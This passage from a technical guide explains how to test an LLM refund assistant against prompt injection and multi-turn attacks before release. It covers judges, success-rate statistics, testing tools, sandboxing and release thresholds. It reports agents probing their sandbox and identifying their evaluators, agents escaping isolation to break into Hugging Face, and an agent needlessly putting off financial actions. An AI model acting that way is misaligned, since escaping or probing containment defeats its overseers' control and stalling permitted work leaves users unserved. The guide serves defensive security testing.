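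Testers should also read some of the replies that the judge passed. In NVISO's demonstration, the judge missed one successful attack, and correcting this lowered the share of tests passed from 93.33% to 86.66%. Those figures are consistent with a run of only 15 tests, in which one mistake changes the result by almost seven points.

### When the judge changes

A flawed judge can still be useful for comparing two versions of a system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. The formula above mostly supports this. With the same judge, a real rise of 10 percentage points in the attack success rate would appear as a rise of 8.5 points (10 × (0.90 − 0.05)), so the comparison would get the direction right but understate the change.

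The judge's error rates may change, though, even if the judge doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. If the shop's new model refuses in an unfamiliar style and the judge now wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate rises from 6.7% to 11.6% while the true rate stays at 2%.

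The judge can also change, since it is often a rented model that its provider updates. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had different judges score the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most of the average scores, by up to 0.07. Keeping the model but giving it a stricter scoring prompt lowered them by up to 0.15 on one set of answers and 0.23 on another. On a dashboard, the drop caused by the stricter prompt would look like a decline in the product, even though the answers were the same.

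Li's remedy is to have the current judge rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. If the scores shift, the judge must have changed, because the answers have not. With 200 answers, scored often, the method detected the change of model in all 60 simulated runs on one data set and in 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 answers, scored less often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

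Li tested quality scores rather than security verdicts, but the same check suits a deployment gate. Before each run, the shop could have the judge mark a stored set of old attacks and replies. If its verdicts on that set have changed since the last run, the team should fix the judge before blaming the new release for a change in test results.

### Three success rates from one set of results

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" can mean several things. Suppose a tester attacks the refund assistant with four goals and makes ten attempts at each.

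| Attacker's goal | Successes in 10 attempts | Chance that 3 of those attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| A refund larger than the order | 5 | 92% |
| A refund to someone else's account | 1 | 30% |
| Another customer's address | 0 | 0% |
| The planted voucher code | 0 | 0% |

The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, or 6 out of 40 (15%). The rate per goal is the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, or 2 out of 4 (50%). The rate after *k* attempts is the share of goals that an attacker could expect to reach with *k* tries at each goal. For three tries, it is the average of the last column, or 30%. (For the first goal, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 10 of them contain no success.) A report on the same 40 attempts could therefore give a success rate of 15%, 30% or 50%.

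If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that at *p* = 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance. But a team can't simply use its overall success rate as *p*. With a rate of 15% and ten attempts, the formula gives 80%. The attacker in the table reached only half the goals, because most of the successes were against a single goal.

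Published comparisons sometimes mix these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% was based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, but the 31% was based on just one reply. They also sampled 50 replies to each of a set of harmful requests from an old Llama 2 model, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

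The right rate for the shop depends on what an attacker can do. Someone who can send ten emails under ten names gets ten attempts, so the success rate after ten attempts is a better guide to the risk than the rate per attempt. The rate per attempt is still useful for comparing versions, because it also shows changes in how often attackers reach goals they already reach. A reported rate means little without the number of attempts.

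### Fixed, adaptive and multi-turn attacks

A fixed suite replays the same stored attacks against every version, which makes the results easy to compare. An adaptive attack changes in response to the system's answers, so it gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. But its result also depends on the attacker's skill and budget, which is why Franco's change of attacker made the Fable comparison hard to interpret. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on one agent but let through 28.0% of adaptive attacks.

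Tests also differ in length. A single-turn test sends one message, while a multi-turn test continues the conversation. In a multi-turn attack, a customer might first get the assistant to agree that late parcels deserve compensation, then that this parcel was late, and then ask for the money. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, one simple single-turn attack never worked on o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, but a multi-turn attack succeeded 53% of the time. They suggest that safety training consists mostly of short exchanges.

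*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of ten-turn attacks, recommends scoring every round, because a single final verdict hides partial compliance during the conversation. The attacking model can also distort a result. In this study it sometimes refused to attack Gemini, so Gemini received fewer real attacks than the other models, and the 20% attack success rate against it isn't comparable with the 40% against Claude.

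### Testing agents with simulated tools

Researchers give agents simulated tools so that a successful attack doesn't pay out real money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a widely used test environment, AgentDojo, which imitates office software, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's instruction appears where an agent would normally find text from a stranger, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, code checks what it did, such as whether it sent an email or transferred money.

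AgentDojo also runs each attacker's task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. This is a useful control because an agent that can't do the task even when asked will seem to resist the attack.

*SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 such pairs. The test measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so during an attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. Both tasks can succeed in the same run. For example, an assistant may answer a customer's question correctly and also send money to the attacker.

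Newer environments cover more situations. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which adds shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and everyday tasks. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. This makes it closer to the refund assistant's work. Ma and colleagues describe DTap, which has more than fifty simulated environments modelled on systems such as PayPal and Google Workspace. AutoDojo adds adaptive attacks to AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

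For its own tests, the shop could build a fake order database and a payment tool that records refunds without sending them. If the real payment software rejects refunds above £50 but the simulated version accepts any amount, the test still measures the model's judgement but overstates how much a thief could take. Copying the limit into the simulation gives a better estimate of the loss, and recording the rejected calls still shows when the model was fooled.

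### Legitimate requests that the assistant refuses

An assistant that never pays a refund would pass every test described so far. Xu and colleagues warn that a defence that always produces safe but empty answers can score well when only attack success is measured. The tests for *Render Before Reading* ran into a milder version of this problem. No attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with the default system prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to proceed, so that they could measure its resistance to attack rather than its reluctance to act.

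A security test therefore also needs to measure the share of legitimate requests that the assistant wrongly refuses. The most useful test cases are honest requests that look suspicious. A customer might write "please ignore my last email, I've found the receipt", which resembles a prompt injection, or might truthfully say that a staff member promised a refund. The test should count unnecessary referrals to a person separately, since they delay the customer and take up staff time even if the refund eventually arrives.

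Filters can cause the same problem. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmless requests to several models acting as safety filters. Jev, a specialised commercial judge, flagged 27% of them, and general-purpose language models flagged 9% to 17%. The requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customer email would probably cause fewer false alarms. But even a 5% rate would affect 50 of every 1,000 honest customers.

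Every result should report both the rate of successful attacks and the rate of wrongful refusals. If a new system prompt cuts successful attacks from 4% to 1% but raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 12%, the shop has to decide whether the added security is worth the extra refusals. If the team saw only the attack rate, it would consider the new prompt an improvement and release it.

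## How a security gate works inside a deployment pipeline

Suppose the late-parcel sentence in the system prompt lets the assistant refund the delivery charge when a parcel arrives more than five days late. The gate has to use these measurements to determine how much easier that sentence makes it to claim a refund falsely.

### From the edit to the first attack

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows colleagues which lines differ. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, the guide to a widely used testing tool, includes an example pipeline that starts whenever a pull request changes the prompts folder or the tool's configuration file. The late-parcel sentence would start this pipeline, but a higher refund limit in the payment software or a new page in the retrieval index would not, because both are stored elsewhere. The shop therefore has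 to list every place where a release can begin and connect each one to the pipeline.

In the same example, the rule for passing is in a third file, and editing that file doesn't trigger the pipeline. An employee could relax the rule without starting a test, so the shop should require a second person to approve any change to the gate.

The pipeline then builds a temporary copy of the live assistant with the edited prompt, invented orders and a simulated payment tool. It makes a fresh copy for each attack, because one attack may leave behind notes or altered orders that affect the next.

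Then the pipeline selects the tests. A core set should run every time, since a new sentence can weaken rules elsewhere in the prompt. But the stored attacks were written before the late-parcel rule and can't exploit it, so somebody has to write a few that do, such as a claim that a parcel came late when the order record shows it was on time. Suppose this gives 60 attacks and 20 honest requests, and some of the honest requests are truthful complaints about late parcels. Running each test five times, to allow for chance, makes 400 runs.

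### Scoring and the decision

After each run, code compares the simulated payments with the orders that qualify, and a judge reads the conversation for improper promises. Many judges return a score rather than a yes or no, so the team must choose a cut-off. According to NVIDIA's *Scan evaluation*, the company's testing tool garak counts a score of 0.5 or more as a hit. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses 0.3 by default, which includes attacks that gained only partial cooperation. Raising its cut-off to 0.7 limits the count to substantial compromises. This can lower the attack success rate for the same conversations, so the team must use the same cut-off for every version.

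Some runs end in an error, often because the provider limits how many requests a customer can send. DefectDojo, a program that collects results from security scanners, treats a run that ends this way as no evidence either way, because the attack never finished. Promptfoo's example gate ignores errors and divides passed tests by passed plus failed tests. If 380 of the shop's 400 runs hit a rate limit and the other 20 pass, this formula gives a pass rate of 100%, so a gate needs a separate limit on errors.

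To show whether the edit made the assistant easier to attack, the gate needs a baseline as well as a pass mark. The baseline is the set of results for the version now serving customers. Reusing stored results is free, but the provider or the judge may have changed since the team collected them. Testing both versions side by side avoids this problem if the replies are new, but costs twice as much. Promptfoo recommends caching replies to speed up pipelines, and its example keeps them for 24 hours. A cached reply only records how the model answered earlier, and reusing it five times doesn't give five samples, so the shop should turn the cache off for security runs.

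In outline, the gate works as follows:

```
gate(candidate, live_version, tests, repeats, rules):

    if the judge mislabels too many of its stored examples:
        return HOLD

    for each version in (candidate, live_version):
        for each test in tests:
            repeat the following `repeats` times:
                start a fresh copy with simulated tools
                run the test
                record success, failure, unclear or error

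    if errors and unclear results exceed rules.max_missing:
        return HOLD
    if candidate allows any outcome in rules.never:
        return BLOCK
    if candidate is clearly easier to attack than live_version:
        return BLOCK
    if candidate refuses clearly more honest requests:
        return HOLD
    return PASS
```

HOLD sends the case to a person. BLOCK stops the release until someone changes the edit or signs an override. `rules.never` lists outcomes that the shop won't accept even once, such as a refund to a stranger's account. "Clearly" needs a statistical definition, because two equally secure versions will rarely get identical scores.

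The gate passes its verdict to the pipeline as an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success, and any other number means failure. Grafana, which makes the load-testing tool k6, warns that a script can hide a failed test if it prints "Test complete" afterwards, because the successful print makes the script return zero. Grafana advises setting a threshold that is certain to fail and confirming that the pipeline marks the job as failed. The shop can check its gate the same way, using a deliberately weak prompt that tells the assistant to believe every customer. If that version reaches the deployment step, the gate is broken, regardless of what its dashboard shows.

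### Overriding a failed gate

Suppose the late-parcel sentence fails because, in three of five runs, the copy refunds delivery on a parcel that arrived on time, which the live version never does. The best fix is probably to have the payment software check the delivery date itself, but that may take a week to build. Meanwhile, a courier strike has left hundreds of honest customers waiting, and each false refund would cost only £4. Releasing the edit despite the failure is an override, and it may well be the right decision here.

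The shop can limit the risk by controlling who may override the gate and for how long. Someone other than the edit's author should decide, and should record the failed tests, the reason for the override and the largest loss the shop expects. The permission should cover only that release and expire after, say, a week, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent. The permission can also carry a restriction, such as a daily cap on late-parcel refunds.

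If a failure is a false alarm, for example because the judge misread a polite refusal as a promise, someone should correct that verdict and let the gate recalculate the result. Palo Alto Networks' *Override Attack Success Status* describes such a feature in a commercial testing product. Users review the judge's reasoning, correct individual verdicts and regenerate the report, and the software records each correction.

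Teams can also use corrections to get around the gate. A team with a deadline has a reason to relabel successful attacks as false alarms until the release passes, and the records will then show no override. Having a second person review each correction makes this harder.

### Gradual rollout, rollback and new tests

Once the edit has passed or received an override, the pipeline can send it to a small share of customers first, perhaps 5% for a day, while staff watch refund totals and complaints. This gradual rollout is a good way to catch mistakes that affect ordinary customers, and it limits the loss from a weakness that the tests missed, but it seldom reveals security regressions. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day and one in 1,000 is an attack. The new version then gets 50 conversations, and the chance that even one of them is an attack is about 5%.

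If the new version does pay false claims, the shop returns to the old one. This is quick only if the pipeline has stored the old prompt, model name and settings together. Restoring them doesn't remove notes that an attacker planted in the assistant's memory in the meantime, so staff have to check the memory separately.

The team then adds the successful attack to the test suite, after confirming that it works against the faulty version and fails against the repaired one. A single email is a narrow test, as the team behind NVISO's chatbot discovered when a user found a variation it had never tried. It helps to add several rewordings and to withhold some of them from the person who writes the fix. After each addition, the team also has to run the new tests on the live version, or the candidate will look worse only because it was tested on harder cases.

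### Minutes, hours and days

The shop can't run every test on every edit. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), a study of a marketing assistant, found that each extra test added about six seconds when tests ran one after another. At that speed, the shop's 400 runs take 40 minutes, and the runs on the live version take another 40. With ten tests running at once, both sets finish in about eight minutes, if the provider allows that many requests.

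A suite the size of AgentDojo, with its 949 pairs of tasks, is too slow for this. Ten repeats of each pair would take almost 16 hours one at a time, or about 95 minutes ten at a time. That is reasonable overnight. An adaptive campaign against a new model takes longer still, because the attacker revises its messages and people need time to read the apparent successes. The shop might divide its testing like this:

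| When | What runs | Rough time | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 80 tests, five times each, on both versions | 8 minutes | The edit waits |
| Every night | About 950 tests, ten times each, on the live version | 95 minutes | Staff restrict the assistant or roll it back |
| New model | The whole suite and an adaptive campaign | Days | The shop keeps the old model for now |

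Promptfoo's examples similarly split the work, running quality tests on pull requests and a security scan every night. The nightly run isn't strictly a gate, because the version it tests is already live. An edit that passes the eight-minute test at noon may leave the system open to attack until the next morning. The nightly run can also reveal an unannounced change by the provider.

Importance is as useful as cost for choosing which attacks to include in the quick run. NVIDIA's *garak.probes._tier* ranks garak's attacks for users who can run only a few. Attacks should rank higher if they indicate a security risk, depend on a common configuration or test resistance to hostile prompts. NVIDIA's current definitions count a pass rate as low only below 40%, which is lenient for a product that pays out money. The refund assistant needs the stricter reading that the same page suggests for deployed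 systems, in which any failure in the top tier may indicate an exploitable weakness.

A new model justifies the adaptive campaign because the stored attacks are based on experience with the old model and may miss the new one's weaknesses. The team gives an attacking model the shop's list of attack goals, such as obtaining an undeserved refund, and a fixed number of tries at each. A shop with twenty goals needs far fewer attempts than Franco made. Unlike Franco, it should use the same attacker and the same number of tries against the old and new models.

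### Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT and Inspect

Four open-source tools can do much of this work, though they leave different parts of the gate for the shop to write.

Promptfoo comes closest to a complete gate. It can generate attacks, such as attempts to extract personal data, and replay them later, which gives the shop a fixed suite. It counts passes, failures and errors, and can be set to fail the pipeline step if any test fails. Its guide shows how to block releases below a 95% pass rate, and the software registry Ecosyste.ms lists a similar threshold setting in Promptfoo's add-on for GitHub. Over 400 runs, a 95% rule would allow 20 failures, even if all 20 revealed a customer's address. Separate limits for each attacker goal would prevent this.

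OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, continue the open-source project, and build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for business agents. It said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Anyone can inspect the open-source code, but a company that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a rival's may still want some test attacks from another source.

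NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a program, now at version 0.18.0, with more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts meant to cause one kind of failure. Detectors then score the replies. The program can test a bare model or a whole application. It sends each prompt five times by default, and if any reply is bad, it prints FAIL and the failure rate. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists options for repeats, cut-offs and confidence intervals, but none makes a pipeline fail, so the shop needs a short script that reads the report and applies the shop's own rule.

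garak can also reduce a whole run to one score between 1 and 5, which looks convenient for a gate. In NVIDIA's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the company says that relying on this score instead of the full report is itself a security risk. Scores are comparable only between runs with the same version and configuration of garak, and they will most likely get worse as garak is updated. A shop that updated garak and its assistant in the same week could easily blame the wrong one.

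Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, suits longer attacks that adapt to the target's replies. It can reach a complete application over the web or through an automated browser, so the shop can test the assistant rather than the model alone. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a scan combines a scenario, which defines what to test, with a target and a configuration. Microsoft recommends the `pyrit_scan` command for pipelines. The settings in *PyRIT Scan* cover parallel attacks, retries and labels such as a release number, but they don't include a pass mark. PyRIT records each attack as a success, a failure, undetermined or an error, and the shop has to decide which combination of results blocks a release.

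*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that PyRIT's judge also controls the attack, because a multi-turn attack ends as soon as the judge returns "true". A false alarm therefore counts a failed attack as a success and ends the conversation before a real success could occur. Microsoft's team checked its judges against several hundred replies that people had graded. PyRIT stores the resulting accuracy figures under a code computed from the judge's model, instructions and other settings. The gate can use this code to confirm that the same judge scored both versions.

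The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for writing evaluations. It suits a shop that wants to write its own tests with simulated orders and payments and set its own pass rule. By default, Inspect averages the repeats of each test and then combines the results across tests, according to the institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. This gives a rate per attempt, which can hide how many goals the attacker reached. Users can choose a different way to combine repeats.

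All four tools change often, and a new version can alter the results. Inspect's changelog lists eight versions between 14 and 31 October 2026, ending with 0.3.287. An earlier October release came with a warning that baselines might shift for some tests that mix text with images. Promptfoo's examples install the latest version for every run, which keeps the attacks current but makes comparisons with earlier results unreliable. It is safer to keep the tool at one version, and to test the live assistant again whenever the team updates it.

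### Keeping test attacks away from real systems

The team has to plan for attacks that succeed. Simulated tools protect the shop's money but not its secrets. If the copy held the shop's database password, an attack could extract it and leave it in test logs that many employees can read. The copy should therefore contain only invented customers and no production secrets. Promptfoo also recommends restricting outbound network access and offers settings that remove replies and test data from saved results.

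The copy still has to reach the model, which normally requires a secret key. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps this key outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent's commands run). A trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model for the agent. The sandbox blocks outbound connections by default, and METR's setup prevents a test from enabling internet access when the evaluation doesn't allow it.

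According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, a sandbox in Inspect isolates only the work that a tool explicitly sends to it. The rest of the tool's code runs outside, and so does web search. Docker runs the sandbox, and the configuration that Inspect normally generates for it cuts off network access. A custom configuration replaces the generated one completely, and Docker's own default allows outbound internet access. A developer who writes a custom configuration to add a second simulated server can therefore reconnect the tests to the internet by leaving out one line.

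The UK AI Security Institute warns against relying on a restricted user account inside the sandbox, since a capable model may gain full control there. From version 0.3.280, Inspect by default blocks shared folders through which a test could write to the host computer. Even without escaping, an agent can learn a lot from its surroundings. In April 2026, the institute ran an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

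In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in its August investigation. The refund assistant can't run commands, so its copy is far less dangerous. But if the shop gives an attacking agent a command line for the new-model campaign, that agent needs the strictest isolation available.

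### A gate that ran 38 times

Maiorano's study describes how a complete gate behaved over four weeks. The gate tested a marketing analysis assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which eight agents divided tasks such as filtering input, research and writing the reply. Only people inside the company used the assistant, which had not yet launched. Each time a developer merged code into the main version, the pipeline tested the assistant in a separate environment. The gate ran 38 times over more than 20 releases, while the main test suite grew from 59 to 133 tests.

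The tests included ordinary requests, long tasks with several tools, questions about features that don't exist, and attacks. One attack tells the assistant to drop its role and print a secret key. The gate calculated five measures:

| Measure | Pass mark | Immediate rejection | Result over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
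| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | – | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers with evidence, where the task needed it | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

A build that met all five marks got the decision "promote". If any measure fell below 70% of its mark, the decision was "rollback", which here meant rejecting the new build rather than withdrawing a live one. A result in between meant "hold", and an engineer would then examine it.

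The gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and held none, so the study contains no example of an engineer deciding a borderline case. It rejected the first two builds because only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. That figure rose to 100% in the third build.

The published pseudocode treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, which is an easy mistake to make in a gate. As written, it would reject an assistant for answering too quickly and would have promoted none of the 38 builds. The real gate must have worked differently, since its log shows 36 promotions. A trial run with a build that should pass would expose this kind of mistake, just as a deliberately weak prompt exposes a lost exit code.

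The gate ran fast enough for a deployment pipeline, with a median run of about 407 seconds and a longest run of a little over 13 minutes. However, the pseudocode sends each test only once, which is part of the reason the runs were so short. Sending each test five times would lengthen the median run to about 34 minutes unless tests ran in parallel.

Maiorano also had two people judge 60 individual tests without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83.3% of the tests, and with the gate on 66.7% and 63.3%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which zero means no better than chance, was 0.167 between the gate and the first person and 0.000 between the gate and the second. Part of the reason is that 16 of the 20 tests the gate failed were only too slow, which the two people couldn't tell from the text. But a model judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had passed,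 for faults such as invented product features. Maiorano takes the disagreement as a sign that the two kinds of check complement each other. That is plausible, but it also means that the gate passed some bad answers.

The evidence on security is much weaker. Maiorano recalculated every decision with one measure removed at a time. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions, whereas removing the citation measure would have led the gate to promote both rejected builds. The safety score was also identical in all runs with the same number of tests. For example, it was 97.0% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96.0% in all eight with 106. Most likely the same few safety tests failed every time, and the gate promoted the builds anyway because 96% is above the pass mark.

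The study therefore shows that a team can run a gate on every merge, but not that the gate stops security regressions. It may be that no release in those four weeks made the assistant easier to attack, or that some did and the tests were too coarse to detect it. Maiorano could have distinguished these possibilities by submitting a build with deliberately weakened safeguards and checking whether the gate rejected it.

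## When a test result should block a release

The shop's gate blocks a new version that is "clearly" easier to attack than the live one. The team has to define "clearly" before it sees the results of the 300 attack runs on each version.

### What a few runs can show

A single run per attack is a poor basis for deciding whether to block a release. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions.

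Ten runs show how a model usually answers, but they can miss a rare failure. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. With random sampling turned off and one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With sampling turned on and 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

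The late-parcel sentence shows how little five runs prove about a difference. The new version paid a false claim in three runs out of five, and the live version in none. Suppose both versions were equally vulnerable, so that the three successes fell at random among the ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten, and in 10 of them all three belong to the new version. The chance of this result is therefore 8.3%, which is above the conventional 5% cut-off. Six successes in ten runs against none in ten would have a chance of only 0.5%. (This calculation is Fisher's exact test.)

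The three payments do prove that the new version can pay that claim. One such payment would be enough to block the release if it were on the shop's "never" list. If the live version also pays the claim, though, blocking the new one protects nobody, and the shop has to repair both versions.

### No successes in 300 runs

Suppose instead that all 300 attack runs on the new version fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every run has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

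(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, the upper bound after *n* runs without a success is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is too rough for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
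|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shop's 300 runs may not be independent, because they contain only 60 different attacks. If each attack either always works or never works, repeating it adds no information, and the 300 runs count as only 60. The upper bound is then about 5%. The correct bound probably lies between 1% and 5%. A team learns most about attacks in general by testing many different ones, and it can repeat a single attack to measure how often that one works.

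### A fixed limit or a comparison with the live version

An absolute limit blocks a release if the release's attack success rate is above a set figure, such as 3%. The shop can choose this figure by estimating its losses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. If the shop faces one attack a day and limits refunds to £50, a 2% success rate would cost it at most about £365 a year, and a 5% rate about £910.

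The shop might reasonably accept either loss. But the formula holds only if attempts are independent and attackers don't adapt, and a thief who finds an email that works will send it again. The right limit also depends on what counts as a failure, so one that suits false refunds may be far too loose for leaked addresses. People also have to check the flagged replies before the gate applies the limit.

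The team must also allow for chance. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, replaces pass and fail with three verdicts. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well. A version passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and a person decides. With 300 runs and a 3% limit, the rule works like this:

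| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% | Pass |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9–4.3% | Inconclusive |
| 15 | 5% | 3.1–8.1% | Fail |

Anything from 4 to 14 successes is inconclusive, so a version with a true rate of 2% would go to a person about 85% of the time, even though it meets the limit. The shop's nightly suite is better for checking an absolute limit, because its 9,500 runs would narrow the interval around 2% to roughly 1.7–2.3%.

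An absolute limit can also hide a large change. If the attack success rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, attacks succeed five times as often, yet the new version still passes. A relative rule would catch this by blocking any version whose rate exceeds the live version's by more than a set margin, say one percentage point.

Relative rules have the opposite weakness, because small losses add up. Suppose each of the shop's 100 prompt edits in a year raises the success rate by 0.2 points. Every edit is within the margin, but the rate climbs from 2% to 22% by the end of the year. Detecting a single 0.2-point step would take about 64,000 runs per version, so testing each edit more thoroughly is impractical. The shop can also compare new versions with a fixed reference, such as the version its auditors last examined. After 15 edits the gap would be three points, which is much easier to detect. An absolute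 limit would also stop the climb eventually.

A relative rule must also specify what happens when there is too little data. If the gate blocks a version only when the data show that it is worse, a team can pass by hardly testing. It is safer to pass a version only when the data rule out a rise larger than the margin, so that too little testing leads to a hold, though this delays some harmless releases. With a three-point margin and a true rate of 2% for both versions, an unchanged release needs about 270 runs per version to have an 80% chance of passing. Bhardwaj's rule for regressions also withholds a pass unless the test was large enough to detect the regression that matters.

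### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the shop wants to notice if the attack success rate rises from 2% to 5%. It must choose two error rates. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This second figure is the test's power. A standard formula then gives the number of runs for each version:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 460

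The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which checks only for a rise, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two results vary by chance. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs. The times below assume six seconds per run and ten runs at once, as in the shop's gate.

| Rise to detect | Runs per version | Time for both versions |
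|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 106 | 2 minutes |
| 2% to 5% | 461 | 9 minutes |
| 2% to 3% | 3,011 | 1 hour |
| 2% to 2.5% | about 10,900 | 3.6 hours |

With 300 attack runs per version, the shop's gate has only a 64% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5%. Its 100 runs of honest requests are enough to detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 12%, which takes about 80 runs, but they would often miss a rise to 5%.

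Some teams try to reduce the number of test runs by using only part of a suite. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full benchmark score from a partial run and the results of earlier versions. The study measured how close these estimates came to the full score, but not whether they would catch a regression or lead to the right release decision, so teams can't yet rely on them for a release gate.

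### Twenty checks and false blocks

Separate checks for each of the shop's twenty attacker goals would cause more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 64% of harmless releases would be blocked (1 − 0.95^20). Over 104 releases a year, that is about 67 false blocks, and the team would soon learn to override the gate without reading the results.

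The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so the check for each goal has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the checks are related. That still allows about five false blocks a year.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction, which gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni but detects slightly more regressions. Each check produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the versions were equally secure. The gate sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0010, 0.0026 and 0.0200. The first is below 0.0025, so it counts as a regression. The second is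 just below 0.00263, so it counts too, though Bonferroni would have missed it because it compares every p-value with 0.0025. The third is above 0.00278, so neither it nor any of the remaining results counts.

Both corrections make real regressions harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 990 runs per goal and version instead of 460. Testing twenty goals on two versions would then take nearly 40,000 runs and more than six hours. The nightly suite has only about 475 runs per goal.

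An approach that needs fewer runs is to repeat only the checks that raise an alarm, using fresh runs, and to block the release only if the alarm returns. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, which again keeps the total chance of a false block across twenty goals just under 5%. The drawback is lower power, since a test that detects a regression 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

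For the shop, these pieces could fit together as follows:

| Check | When | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes on the "never" list | Every edit | Block after one success |
| Overall attack rate against the live version | Every edit | Block if clearly higher, hold if a three-point rise is still possible |
| Overall attack rate against the 3% limit and the reference version | Every night | Restrict the assistant or roll it back |
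| Each of the twenty goals, with the Holm correction | Every night | Investigate that goal |

With 300 runs per version, the second check would still send about one in six harmless edits to a person. The shop can reduce that share by running more attacks or accepting a wider margin.

### Stopping a test early

Completing a fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer is obvious after fifty. But the team can't repeat an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop at the first alarm, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. Applying a standard two-sided test at ten evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

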